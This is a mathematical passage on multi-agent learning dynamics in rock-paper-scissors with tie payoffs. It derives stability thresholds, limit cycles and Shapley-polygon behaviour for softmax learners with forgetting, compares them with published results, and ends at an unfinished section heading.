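A later result supports the 2002 paper's expectation that chaos would be more common in larger games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studied games with random payoffs and many actions per player. The range of parameters in which learning converged to a fixed point shrank towards zero as the number of players grew. The players in these games adapt to past payoffs without forecasting, so the conjecture about sophisticated learners remains open.

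### When a tie costs or pays the pair

Outside the zero-sum case, E is no longer constant. When the two players' payoffs are added together, wins and losses cancel and only ties remain, so

dE/dt = (ε_X + ε_Y)·(P − 1/3),

where P is the current probability of a tie. At the centre P is exactly 1/3. If a tie costs the pair something on balance, E rises whenever ties are rarer than that. If a tie benefits the pair, E rises whenever ties are more common.

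In both cases the centre becomes a saddle, as Olszowiec (2016) showed in *Complex behaviour in cyclic competition bimatrix games*. Two of its eigenvalues have negative real parts and two have positive ones, so some disturbances die out while others grow. When the tie payoffs are small, the growth rate is about |ε_X + ε_Y|/6. If ε_X + ε_Y is 0.05 or −0.05, a growing disturbance gets about 9 per cent larger per revolution.

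**Ties that cost.** With ε_X = −0.1 and ε_Y = 0.05, Sato and colleagues found that the players approach a heteroclinic cycle. Each player uses almost pure strategies in turn and stays longer with each one. The players move alternately, and whoever is losing switches to the action that beats the opponent:

| X | Y | Winner | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | Y | X to scissors |
| Scissors | Paper | X | Y to rock |
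| Scissors | Rock | Y | X to paper |
| Paper | Rock | X | Y to scissors |
| Paper | Scissors | Y | X to rock |
| Rock | Scissors | X | Y to paper |

The cycle contains no ties, so P is close to zero and E rises by 0.05/3, or about 0.017, per unit of time. The pair's combined payoff is also slightly higher than at the equilibrium, where a third of the rounds would end in ties, which lower it.

The 2002 paper describes the time spent near each pure strategy as growing linearly, in contrast to the exponential growth in the single-population replicator equation. In their later study, Sato and colleagues explained that the growth is geometric but so slow that it looks linear. When E is large, the equations in log-probabilities give a stay of about 1.2E units of time with each action. E grows by about 0.017 per unit of time, so each stay is about 2 per cent longer than the one before. After ten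 changes of action the stays are 22 per cent longer, close to the 20 per cent that linear growth would give. After a hundred changes they are about seven times as long, whereas linear growth would triple them.

Garrido-da-Silva and Castro (2016), in *Cyclic dominance in a two-person Rock-Scissors-Paper game*, proved that this cycle attracts almost all nearby trajectories when ε_X + ε_Y is negative. The exceptions start in a thin cusp-shaped region. When the sum is positive, the cycle is completely unstable.

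With ε_X = 0.1 and ε_Y = −0.05, the tie-free cycle would lower E by about 0.017 per unit of time, which pushes the players away from it. They can leave the cycle through ties. When X is losing with rock against paper, X would do better with either scissors, which wins, or paper, which ties. Sato and colleagues point out that X can therefore move to paper and leave the cycle, and the paths branch in this way repeatedly. In their simulations, E still rose in the long run, so ties must have made up more than a third of play. The players again spent longer and longer near pure strategies, but the lengths of the stays and the order of the visits were irregular. Sato and colleagues call this an infinitely persistent chaotic transient, in which the trajectory keeps approaching the edge of the state space without ever settling into one cycle.

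The theorems of Garrido-da-Silva and Castro are consistent with this. By their conditions, none of the five cycles they examined among the pure strategies attracts nearby play at these tie payoffs. Regular cycling can return when tie payoffs are much higher. With ε_X = 0.6 and ε_Y = 0.5, for instance, their conditions are met for a cycle that alternates between ties and losses for X, because X keeps settling for a tie instead of a win. This cycle attracts play from some nearby starting points.

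The evidence for how irregular the motion is still comes partly from simulation. Aguiar and Castro claimed in 2010 that trajectories near the edge could follow any sequence of outcomes. Olszowiec found an error in their argument and proved that the sequence tie, win, loss, tie is impossible close enough to the edge. Olszowiec also found that the numerical results of Sato and his co-authors disagree with one another, but could not prove how the chaos arises.

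Real learners could not follow either kind of motion for long. Once ties are rare in the first example, E grows by 17 over 1,000 units of time (10,000 rounds at β = 0.1), and the probability of the rarest action falls to roughly one in a billion. A learner that sees only its own rewards would then almost never play that action again, even when it became the best reply.

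## When the equilibrium loses stability

Without forgetting, some small disturbances grow at a rate of about |ε_X + ε_Y|/6 whenever the game is not zero-sum. At a positive temperature, the equilibrium is stable if forgetting damps these disturbances faster than they would otherwise grow. For rock-paper-scissors, the threshold has an exact formula.

### One strategy playing itself

Take the equation in log-probabilities for a single strategy that plays itself, with β = 1:

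dp/dt = A·softmax(p) − T·p.

Near the centre the three entries of p are small and add up to zero. Since exp(pᵢ) is then close to 1 + pᵢ, softmax gives each action a probability of 1/3 + pᵢ/3. If p = (a, b, c), in the order rock, scissors, paper, the payoffs of the three actions change by

(ε/3)·(a, b, c) + (1/3)·(b − c, c − a, a − b).

The term with ε comes from ties. It points along the disturbance, so it enlarges the disturbance if ε is positive and shrinks it if ε is negative. The other term comes from wins and losses. It lies at right angles to the disturbance, so it turns the disturbance without changing its size. Its length is 1/√3 times that of the disturbance, so the speed of rotation is 1/√3, or 0.577. Forgetting adds −T·(a, b, c). The eigenvalues are therefore

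λ = −T + ε/3 ± i/√3.

The centre is stable when T is above ε/3 and unstable below that. For ε = 0.3, the threshold is 0.1. A disturbance grows by 72 per cent per revolution at T = 0.05 and shrinks by 42 per cent at T = 0.15.

Only a positive ε destabilises self-play, because what matters is how a tie compares with the average of a win and a loss. A player who copies the opponent's action swaps an even mixture of wins and losses for ties. If a win pays w, a loss l and a tie t, the same calculation gives a threshold of

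T = [t − (w + l)/2]/3.

Football scoring gives 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss, so a draw is worth half a point less than the average of a win and a loss. This discourages copying, and self-play is stable at any temperature. Chess scoring (1, ½, 0) makes a draw worth exactly the average, so without forgetting, a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks.

When ε is small, the equilibrium is unstable only if the learner is nearly greedy. At ε = 0.1 the threshold temperature is 0.033, at which a learner is about 20 times as likely to choose one action as another whose estimated value is 0.1 lower.

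### Two separate learners

When two players learn separately, X's payoffs depend on Y's disturbance and Y's on X's. Rotations are easiest to handle with complex numbers, because multiplying by i is a quarter turn. Let u stand for X's disturbance and v for Y's. The same linear approximation gives

du/dt = −T_X·u + (ε_X + i√3)·v/3,
dv/dt = −T_Y·v + (ε_Y + i√3)·u/3.

If both disturbances change in proportion to exp(λt), each derivative equals λ times the disturbance. Multiplying the two equations together then removes u and v:

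(λ + T_X)(λ + T_Y) = [ε_Xε_Y − 3 + i√3(ε_X + ε_Y)]/9.

This quadratic has two solutions. Together with their complex conjugates they make up four eigenvalues, which agree with the ones that Sato and colleagues give. At the threshold a disturbance rotates without growing or shrinking, so λ = iω for some speed ω. The real and imaginary parts of the equation then give

ω² = T_XT_Y + (3 − ε_Xε_Y)/9,
ω(T_X + T_Y) = (ε_X + ε_Y)/(3√3).

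Eliminating ω gives the threshold:

**(T_X + T_Y)·√(T_XT_Y + (3 − ε_Xε_Y)/9) = |ε_X + ε_Y|/(3√3).**

The centre is stable when the left side is larger. If the tie payoffs and temperatures are small, the square root is close to 1/√3 and the condition reduces to T_X + T_Y > |ε_X + ε_Y|/3. To a good approximation, only the sum of the temperatures matters, so more randomness in one player's choices can make up for less in the other's.

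In a zero-sum game the right side is zero, so the centre is stable at any positive temperature. Sato and colleagues state this result on the condition that the two memory-loss rates differ by less than (2/3)(ε_X² + 3). This condition always holds, because the bound is at least 2 and both rates lie between 0 and 1.

Outside the zero-sum case, the sign of ε_X + ε_Y makes no difference. With equal temperatures the thresholds are:

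| ε_X | ε_Y | Self-play | Two separate learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | stable at any T | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.082 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | – | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | – | stable at any positive T |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

For tie payoffs between −1 and 1, the threshold temperature is never above 1/3, so the equilibrium is stable whenever both learners use a temperature above 1/3.

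### The disturbance that self-play hides

The table gives different answers for ε = −0.3, depending on whether one strategy plays itself or two players learn separately. When the players have the same tie payoff and temperature, the four eigenvalues split into two pairs:

- −T + ε/3 ± i/√3, for disturbances that shift both players in the same direction
- −T − ε/3 ± i/√3, for disturbances that shift them in opposite directions

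If ties cost something, the shared disturbances die out even without forgetting, while the opposed ones, which self-play excludes, grow unless T exceeds |ε|/3.

Suppose X plays rock slightly too often and Y slightly too rarely. X's rocks then tie less often than at the equilibrium, and because ties lower payoffs, rock becomes more attractive to X. Y's rocks tie more often, so Y has a reason to play rock even less. X's excess and Y's shortage therefore reinforce each other. Wins and losses also rotate the disturbance, so X's excess moves from rock to scissors to paper. This is the same order as in the tie-free cycle that the players approach when they forget nothing.

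For example, suppose ε = −0.3 and T = 0.05, and X alone shifts slightly away from the centre. This disturbance is the sum of two equal parts, one that moves both players in the same direction and one that moves them in opposite directions. After 20 units of time, the common part has shrunk to a twentieth of its size and the opposed part has nearly tripled. A simulation of self-play would show only the common part and would appear to converge. So would a simulation of the deterministic equation in which both players start with identical probabilities, because they would then stay identical. A proper test needs two learners with different starting points.

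Football scoring is stable in self-play, but two separate learners need a temperature above 0.167 points for the equilibrium to be stable. When ε is positive, the disturbance common to both learners grows, so self-play gives the correct threshold.

### Checking the formula against published simulations

For ε_X = 0.5, ε_Y = −0.3 and T_Y = 0.01, Sato and colleagues report a critical T_X of 0.055008938. The threshold formula reproduces all of these digits. Its right side is 0.2/(3√3) = 0.03849, and at T_X = 0.0550 its left side is 0.0650 × √(0.00055 + 0.35) ≈ 0.0385. The simpler condition on the sum of the temperatures gives a critical T_X of 0.0567.

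Sato and colleagues describe the event at T_X = 0.0550 as a period-doubling bifurcation, but it is a Hopf bifurcation. In a period doubling, a cycle starts to need two rounds instead of one to repeat itself, and a rest point has no period to double. Here, one pair of eigenvalues reaches the imaginary axis at ±0.592i, while the other pair still has a real part of −0.065. As T_X falls further, the real part of the first pair keeps rising, by about half as much as T_X falls. As expected at a Hopf bifurcation, small disturbances begin to grow while rotating with a period of about 10.6 units of time. Sato and colleagues do find period doublings at lower values of T_X, once the learners are already on a cycle.

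Their paper is also inconsistent about which side of the threshold is stable. They first write that the centre is stable when T_X is above the critical value, and later that it becomes unstable there. The first statement is correct. More forgetting can only strengthen the damping here, and their simulations show a stable limit cycle at T_X = 0.025, well below the threshold. At that value the eigenvalue formula gives a growth rate of 0.015, or 17 per cent per revolution.

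Sato and Crutchfield set ε_X to 0.5 and both temperatures to 0.01 in their simulations, and varied ε_Y from −1 to 1. Near ε_Y = −0.5 the left side of the formula is 0.02 × 0.601 = 0.0120, so |0.5 + ε_Y| must be less than 0.0120 × 3√3, or about 0.062, for the centre to be stable. More precisely, the centre is stable for ε_Y between −0.563 and −0.438, about 6 per cent of the range, so these learners settle at the equilibrium only when the game is close to zero-sum.

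The growth rate at the centre is 0.077 at ε_Y = 0.025, where play settles into a limit cycle, and 0.012 at ε_Y = −0.365, where it settles onto a chaotic attractor. A faster escape from the equilibrium therefore does not mean more irregular play afterwards.

### Convergence from any starting point

Eigenvalues describe only small disturbances, so learners that start further from a stable centre may never reach it. Sato and colleagues give an example with three players, in which a player can beat or lose to one or both of the others. If one opponent's action is known and the other opponent plays at random, the chance of a tie is one in three whatever the player does. The tie payoffs therefore do not affect the linear calculation, and the centre is stable at any positive temperature. Yet at T = 0.01 their simulations show a limit cycle for one set of tie payoffs and chaos for another, and they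 expected the system to have several attractors.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium cannot lose stability if both players have positive temperatures. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* proves that learning then converges to the unique quantal response equilibrium from any starting point where all actions have positive probability. The theorem also covers networks of players whose payoffs add up to zero, and weighted versions of these games.

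In rock-paper-scissors, the proof comes down to a single line about E, the sum of the two players' distances from the centre. Forgetting adds two terms to the equation for E:

dE/dt = (ε_X + ε_Y)·(P − 1/3) − T_X·J_X − T_Y·J_Y.

P is again the probability of a tie. J_X is the sum of the relative entropies from the centre to X's mix and from X's mix to the centre, and J_Y is the same for Y. Both are positive except at the centre. In a zero-sum game the term with P vanishes, so E always falls. Since J_X is at least as large as D_X, E shrinks at a rate of at least the lower of the two temperatures.

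In a short simulation at a low temperature, play that is converging can look like a steady cycle. With equal temperatures, a small disturbance shrinks at rate T per unit of time. One unit of time is T/η rounds, so the rate per round is the learning rate η, whatever the temperature. If η = 0.01, a disturbance falls to 37 per cent of its initial size in about 100 rounds. In that time it makes about one revolution at T = 0.1 and nine at T = 0.01.

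**One exploring player.** The theorem requires every temperature to be positive, but the same paper also reports simulations of rock-paper-scissors in which X has T = 0 and only Y explores. At every positive temperature tried for Y, the two players spiralled in towards the centre, although some runs were still approaching it when they ended.

This follows from the equation for E. If T_X = 0, E stops falling only while Y is exactly at the centre. If X is not also at the centre, Y's actions earn different payoffs, so Y moves away and E starts to fall again. E therefore stays constant only at the equilibrium.

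The speed of convergence depends on Y's temperature, T_Y. For ε = 0, a small disturbance shrinks at rate T_Y/2 as long as T_Y is below 1.15. Above that value, convergence becomes slower because Y's choices hardly respond to X, and at T_Y = 10 the rate is only 0.033.

This does not carry over to all zero-sum networks. The paper also studied a chain of seven agents, each rewarded for matching the next agent and mismatching the previous one. When only the first three explored, agents 4 and 6 ended at different mixed strategies in different runs. Without exploration this game has infinitely many Nash equilibria, and exploration by the first three agents did not select a single one for the agents farther along the chain.

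**Games that are not zero-sum.** The equation for E gives a result here too. Let d_X be the list of differences between X's probabilities and 1/3, and d_Y the same for Y. Then P − 1/3 is the sum of the products of their entries, which is at most half of |d_X|² + |d_Y|². The ratio of J_X to |d_X|² is 3 near the centre, and its minimum over the whole triangle is about 2.74, at a mix near 0.59, 0.205 and 0.205. If the players have the same temperature, E therefore falls everywhere when

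T > |ε_X + ε_Y|/5.4.

The centre then attracts every starting point inside the triangles. Instability sets in at about |ε_X + ε_Y|/6, so the two conditions are only about 10 per cent apart. With equal temperatures, a cycle or chaotic orbit can coexist with a stable equilibrium only within that gap, if at all.

The argument based on E is weaker when the temperatures differ. Sato and colleagues describe the centre in their first example as globally stable for all T_X above 0.0550, but the eigenvalues show only that it is stable to small disturbances. With T_Y = 0.01, the argument guarantees convergence from every starting point only for T_X above about 0.13.

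### A guarantee for any game, and its cost

Researchers have also looked for an amount of exploration that guarantees convergence in any game. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, proved that N learners converge to a unique quantal response equilibrium if each player's temperature satisfies

T > δ(N − 1).

The influence bound δ is the most that one opponent can change the reward for an action by switching actions. In rock-paper-scissors an opponent can turn a win into a loss, so δ = 2, and the guarantee for two players requires a temperature above 2. The exact threshold is never above 1/3. At T = 2 no action can become more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the guarantee covers only players who respond weakly to their payoffs.

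The bound is so high because it depends only on the size of the payoffs, not on how far the players' interests conflict. The same paper proves that any positive temperature is enough in a monotone game, where the actions that become more common when the players' strategies change do not gain in payoff on balance. Rock-paper-scissors is monotone only when it is zero-sum. Otherwise, a shift that makes ties more or less common can raise the payoffs of the actions that have gained probability.

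Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, found a tighter bound by adding the two players' payoff tables together, after exchanging the rows and columns of Y's table so that the entries match. In rock-paper-scissors, wins and losses cancel and only ε_X + ε_Y remains, on the diagonal. For two players the condition becomes

T > |ε_X + ε_Y|/2.

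This is about three times the exact threshold. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), explains the reasoning. Exploration changes each player's payoffs, making the game more monotone, and learning converges once this effect outweighs the players' joint payoffs. The proof uses the weakest effect exploration can have, which occurs when a player almost always chooses the same action. At the centre, where rock-paper-scissors loses stability, the effect is three times as strong.

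The first bound grows in proportion to N − 1, where N is the number of players. The 2024 paper shows that who plays whom can matter more than the number of players. If each pair of connected players plays the same game, the two-player bound is multiplied by the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of players who meet and a 0 otherwise. This eigenvalue is N − 1 if everyone plays everyone, 2 if the players form a ring, and √(N − 1) if one central player meets all the others, who meet only that player.

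The exact threshold depends on the same table. Suppose that all players have the same tie payoff ε and temperature T, and that each adds up the payoffs from all its games. Repeating the linear calculation gives the eigenvalues

−T + μ(ε/3 ± i/√3),

where μ is any eigenvalue of the table of connections. For 15 players, the temperatures needed for stability are:

| Network | Exact, ε = 0.1 | Exact, ε = −0.1 | Bound using the network | Bound using only N |
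|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Ring of 15 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.2 | 28 |
| Star of 15 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.37 | 28 |
| All 15 play one another | 0.467 | 0.033 | 1.4 | 28 |

When ties have a positive payoff, the network bound is three times the exact threshold in every row, and both grow with the number of players, N, in a fully connected group. When ties have a negative payoff, the exact threshold in that group stays at 0.033 regardless of N. This is because fifteen players can all shift towards rock together, which makes ties more common, but they cannot all shift away from one another.

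The simulations in the 2024 paper are harder to reconcile with this calculation. They used tie payoffs of 0.01 and −0.05 on each connection, so each tie gave the pair a total payoff of −0.04. The lowest temperature at which all runs converged did not change with N on a ring, as the calculation predicts, but it rose linearly with N when everyone played everyone. One possible reason is that the formula does not apply exactly, because the two players on each connection have different tie payoffs. Another is that the simulations ran the algorithm itself, which has fixed-size updates. Disturbances rotate faster when each player has more opponents, and fixed-size updates can make fast rotation unstable even where the continuous equation is stable.

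## The limit cycle that replaces the equilibrium

In self-play with a positive tie payoff ε, the centre is unstable below the threshold temperature T_c = ε/3. Because the state has only two dimensions, we can work out that the learner ends up on a limit cycle. The cycle is small just below the threshold and becomes a triangle with sharp corners as the temperature approaches zero.

### A push near the centre and a pull near the edges

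Let D be the learner's distance from the centre, as before, and d the list of differences between its probabilities and 1/3. In self-play, wins and losses cancel out of the average payoff, and the equation for the distance becomes

dD/dt = ε|d|² − T·J.

The first term is the push from ties, which reward a learner for concentrating on one action, and it never exceeds 2ε/3. The second term is the pull of forgetting. J contains the logarithm of each probability, so it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. For ε = 0.3 and T = 0.05, the two terms compare as follows.

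| Learner's mix | Outward push | Inward pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.188 | 0.148 |
| 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.199 | 0.230 |

The learner can therefore neither stay near the centre nor reach a corner. It has no other rest point either, because at such a point the log-probabilities p would have to be proportional to the payoffs. The payoffs point at an angle to the deviations d whose tangent is √3/ε, which is more than 60° when ε is below 1. But softmax ranks the actions in the same order as p, and two lists that each sum to zero and rank three actions alike differ in direction by less than 60°. The directions of d and p are therefore too close for p to be proportional to the payoffs. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a bounded trajectory in two dimensions that cannot approach a rest point must approach a closed orbit, so at least one cycle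 surrounds the centre at every temperature between 0 and T_c.

### How large the cycle is

The linear approximation gives the growth rate of a disturbance but not the size at which growth stops. For that, the expansion of softmax has to go two orders further. Write the three log-probabilities as

p = (2r·cos θ, 2r·cos(θ + 120°), 2r·cos(θ + 240°)),

and combine r and θ into one complex number z = r·exp(iθ). Let z̄ be its mirror image, with θ replaced by −θ. Expanding the exponentials up to third order and dividing by their sum gives

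dz/dt = −Tz + (ε/3 + i/√3)·(z + z̄²/2 − r²z/2).

The terms in z reproduce the eigenvalues of the linear calculation. The term in z̄² rotates the opposite way to z and at twice the speed, so it alternately pushes the learner outwards and inwards. At the threshold, its net effect over a revolution is only to change the speed of rotation. The last term always acts as a brake. Averaged over a revolution, the radius near the threshold follows

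**dr/dt = (T_c − T)·r − (T_c/2)·r³.**

This is the cubic normal form of the Hopf bifurcation. Above T_c, both terms are negative and the learner returns to the centre. Below T_c, the radius grows when it is small and shrinks when it is large, and it settles at

r = √(2(1 − T/T_c)).

The cycle is therefore stable and starts from zero size at the threshold. Bifurcations of this kind are called supercritical.

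Because of the square root, the cycle grows quickly at first as the temperature falls below the threshold. For ε = 0.3, the threshold is T_c = 0.1. At a temperature of 0.099, 1 per cent below the threshold, r = 0.141 and each probability swings by 2r/3, or about 0.09, on either side of 1/3. The learner's probability of playing rock therefore ranges from about 24 to 43 per cent over the cycle. To halve the swing, the temperature would have to be four times closer to the threshold.

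The learner also approaches the cycle slowly. Small departures from it shrink at a rate of 2(T_c − T), here 0.002 per unit of time, so they take about 500 units, or 46 revolutions, to fall to 37 per cent of their initial size. With a learning rate of 0.01, that is about 5,000 rounds. A shorter simulation could easily show a spiral that has not yet settled.

Two separate learners with the same positive tie payoff converge to this cycle when the temperature is just below the threshold, because any difference between them dies out. When the tie payoff is negative, the growing disturbance moves the two players in opposite directions. Repeating the expansion for ε = −0.3 also gives a stable cycle, with 0.70 in place of 2 under the square root. At 1 per cent below the threshold, each player's probabilities swing by about 0.06. This cycle is smaller because the opposed motion also produces a weak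 common motion, which further limits the disturbance's growth.

### Why the replicator equation has no limit cycle

At T = 0 the equation for the distance is dD/dt = ε|d|². If ε is positive, the learner moves outwards at every point except the centre, and if ε is negative, it moves inwards. If ε = 0, its distance stays constant, and every starting point lies on a closed orbit. There is therefore no attracting limit cycle at T = 0 for any value of ε.

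In the normal form without forgetting, the growth rate and the nonlinear damping are both proportional to ε, so both vanish at ε = 0 and the bifurcation is degenerate. With forgetting, the growth rate reaches zero at T = ε/3, where the damping is still at full strength.

In their survey *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) report that the replicator equation for three strategies never has an isolated periodic orbit, whatever the payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs still has only three cases: trajectories approach the equilibrium, approach the heteroclinic cycle on the edges of the triangle, or follow closed orbits.

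### Cycles in related models

Almost any nonlinear addition to the replicator equation can remove the degeneracy, but the cycle that results need not be stable.

Mutation acts much like forgetting. If a single population follows the replicator equation and each strategy turns into each of the other two at rate μ, the growth rate at the centre is ε/3 − 3μ, so the threshold is μ = ε/9. Near the edges, mutation pulls harder towards the centre than forgetting does, and a similar expansion gives a cycle half as wide. At 1 per cent below the threshold rate, the frequencies swing by 0.047 around 1/3. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) found the supercritical bifurcation by the same method and compared the predicted cycle with a numerical solution. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) varied which strategies can mutate into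 which and found a stable cycle for every pattern it considered, even with mutation rates close to zero and a game close to zero-sum. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* reports that random payoff changes affecting a whole population at once can also produce stable cycles.

*Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics* (Kuperman, 2026) gives an example with both stable and unstable limit cycles. Each type's growth depends on its own frequency, because rare types have trouble finding mates and common types crowd one another. The cycle is stable when finding mates is hard enough. When it is easier, the bifurcation is subcritical and the unstable cycle separates two outcomes. In part of the zero-sum case, for instance, trajectories that start inside the cycle return to the centre, and those that start outside it approach the edges.

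Kuperman's analysis also shows why forgetting behaves differently. In a zero-sum game with an extra growth term sᵢ for each type, the logarithm of x₁x₂x₃ changes at a rate equal to the sum of (1 − 3xᵢ)sᵢ. For forgetting, sᵢ = −T·log xᵢ, which grows without limit as type i becomes rare, so the edges always repel. Kuperman's term vanishes at the corners and can leave the edges attractive. In *Higher-order dynamics in the replicator equation*, interactions among three individuals at a time also lead to a subcritical bifurcation and an unstable cycle.

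Delayed information can cause cycles without any contribution from ties. Burridge (2018), in *Memory and limit cycles in rock-scissors-paper*, studied a zero-sum game among agents who remember the last m actions they faced. After each interaction, an agent finds the best reply to those actions and shifts its mixed strategy towards it by a small fraction, the update rate. In a group of 100 agents with m = 100, oscillations died out at an update rate of 0.0005 and persisted at 0.001, with a period of about 1,375 interactions per agent.

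Stability depends on the update rate times m², where m is the memory length. A longer memory gives the agents a more accurate sample, so they react more sharply to a small shift in the group, in proportion to √m, which speeds up the rotation. But the information in memory is also m/2 interactions old on average, so the agents respond late and push the group outwards. Burridge's agents average the past twice, in memory and in their slowly changing mix, whereas a softmax learner averages it only once, in its estimates. The extra delay can destabilise the equilibrium even in a zero-sum game.

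In Burridge's simulations, long memories were an advantage only while few agents had them. When successful agents replaced unsuccessful ones and the actions had unequal payoffs, long-memory agents multiplied until there were enough of them to start the cycle. Short-memory agents, whose samples were noisier but more recent, then did better, and the population hovered around the bifurcation point.

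### The learner as a player with beliefs

The model closest to the softmax learner is the logit dynamic, in which a population moves steadily towards its softmax reply to its current state. *Multiple equilibria and limit cycles in evolutionary games with Logit Dynamics* (2012) showed that this dynamic has ordinary Hopf bifurcations and stable limit cycles with only three strategies.

In self-play the two models are the same equation in different variables. Let w be an average of the opponent's past mixes that gives more weight to recent ones, so that dw/dt = T(x − w). Apart from a constant, the learner's estimates equal Aw, its log-probabilities are Aw/T, and

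dw/dt = T·[softmax(Aw/T) − w].

This is the logit dynamic with time slowed down by a factor T. A softmax learner that updates all its estimates at the same rate therefore behaves as if it had watched its opponent, formed a belief w about the opponent's mix and replied to that belief, although it records only rewards.

### What happens as the temperature approaches zero

Now measure time in units of 1/T. As T falls, softmax approaches a strict choice of the best action, and the equation becomes the best-response dynamic

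dw/dt = (best reply to w) − w.

While rock is the best reply, w moves in a straight line towards the rock corner. When paper becomes the best reply, w turns towards the paper corner. When ε is positive, the path settles onto a triangle around the centre, the simplest case of a Shapley polygon.

The time spent on each side follows from the learner's estimates. While the learner plays rock against itself, the estimates for rock, paper and scissors move towards ε, 1 and −1. On a repeating cycle with three equal stages, the highest estimate must have the same value at the start and end of the rock stage. Rock holds that place throughout the stage while moving towards ε, so its estimate must equal ε all along. The three estimates always add up to ε. At the start of the stage, scissors, the action just abandoned, is level with rock at ε, so paper must be at −ε. After a time s, paper's estimate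 is 1 − (1 + ε)·exp(−s), and the learner changes to paper when this reaches ε. Solving for s and returning to the original units gives

**time per action = ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))/T.**

For ε = 0.3 and T = 0.01, this is 0.619/0.01, or about 62 units of time. The change from one action to the next takes only 4 or 5 units. The belief w moves around a triangle whose corners are the rearrangements of (0.55, 0.29, 0.16), while the learner's play is almost pure except during the changes.

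A unit of time is T/η rounds, so the learner keeps each action for ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))/η rounds, which does not depend on the temperature. With ε = 0.3 and η = 0.01, it changes its action about every 62 rounds at any sufficiently low temperature. If the learning rate is so high that only the last round counts, a learner that always took the best reply would change its action every round, from rock to paper to scissors. Umezuki found an attracting cycle of period three that corresponds to this pattern in *Bifurcation analysis of the rock–paper–scissors game with discrete-time logit dynamics* (2018). This cycle can coexist with an attracting closed curve, so the outcome can depend on where the learner starts.

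The learner can follow the triangle only if it updates its estimates for actions it hardly ever plays. At T = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, a learner that has just switched to rock plays paper with probability of about exp(−60), or 10⁻²⁶, so an agent that learns only from its own rewards could not follow the triangle.

At exactly T = 0, the learner weights all past payoffs equally. After time t, its mix is the softmax reply, at temperature 1/t, to the average of past play. Because this effective temperature keeps falling, each stay lasts (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as long as the one before.

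| Tie payoff ε | Time per action at T = 0.01 | Growth of each stay at T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | × 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 62 | × 1.86 |
| 0.5 | 110 | × 3 |
| 0.9 | 294 | × 19 |

For ε = 0.3, the stays become almost 500 times as long over ten changes of action. At any positive temperature, this growth stops once the learner has forgotten the earlier stays.

In *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995) proved for rock-paper-scissors and two other games that the time average of the replicator equation approaches the same polygon as the best-response dynamic. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) gave a rigorous statement that largely explains why replicator time averages and the best-response dynamic agree in many games.

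### Shapley's game

In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley studied fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to all of the opponent's past choices, weighted equally. Theorists had conjectured that the frequencies of the players' choices would always converge to an equilibrium. Julia Robinson had proved this for zero-sum games, and Koichi Miyasawa for two players with two actions each. Shapley found that the conjecture fails once each player has three actions.

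In the numerical example, each player gets 1 in three of the nine outcomes and 0 in the others, and no outcome gives both players 1. After relabelling the actions, this is rock-paper-scissors with ties that are as bad as losses (ε = −1). The players compete over who wins, but both want to avoid a tie, and Shapley thought a counterexample needed this mixture of competition and coordination. Play cycles through the six tie-free pairs of actions in a fixed order. The ratio of each run's length to the previous one's approaches 1.466, the real root of θ³ − θ² = 1, so the frequencies circle the equilibrium at a distance and never converge.

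Shapley's ratio also gives the timing for softmax learners. Suppose that two separate learners have the same tie payoff ε between −1 and 0 and a very low temperature, and that they follow the same six pairs. When X changes from rock to scissors, both actions must have the same estimate. If recent play counts for more and each run has ρ times the weight of the one before, this condition reduces to

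2ρ³ − (1 − ε)ρ² + (1 + ε)ρ − 2 = 0,

and each pair of actions lasts for ln(ρ)/T. For ε = −1 the equation becomes Shapley's. For ε = −0.3 it gives ρ = 1.127, so at T = 0.01 each pair lasts 12 units of time and each player keeps an action for 24.

### Averages that hide the cycle

In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) asked what an observer would see if players follow such a cycle. They call the time average of play around the polygon the TASP ("time average of the Shapley polygon"). If players weight all experience equally, the cycle keeps slowing down and average play never converges. If they give recent experience more weight, they go round at constant speed. The paper proves that average play then approaches the TASP as the noise in the players' choices and their rate of forgetting both fall to zero. Its model has one large population with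 shared beliefs, which gives the same equation as self-play.

In the symmetric game, the TASP is the equal mix, which is also the Nash equilibrium. An observer who recorded only average frequencies would therefore conclude that the learners had reached the equilibrium, although they were playing nearly pure strategies almost all the time. When payoffs are unequal, the TASP often differs only slightly from the equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, a tie gives a payoff of 0, a win gives 1, and a loss gives −2 or −3. The equilibrium is (0.28, 0.31, 0.41), and the TASP is (0.29, 0.34, 0.37).

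Benaïm and colleagues therefore built a game in which the two predictions differ widely. They took rock-paper-scissors with wins of 1 and losses of 3 and added a fourth action, which earns −0.1 against each of the other three, while they earn 0.1 against it. The fourth action is never the best reply to any single action. Players choose it 85 per cent of the time at the equilibrium and never on the cycle.

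### Which cycles are stable

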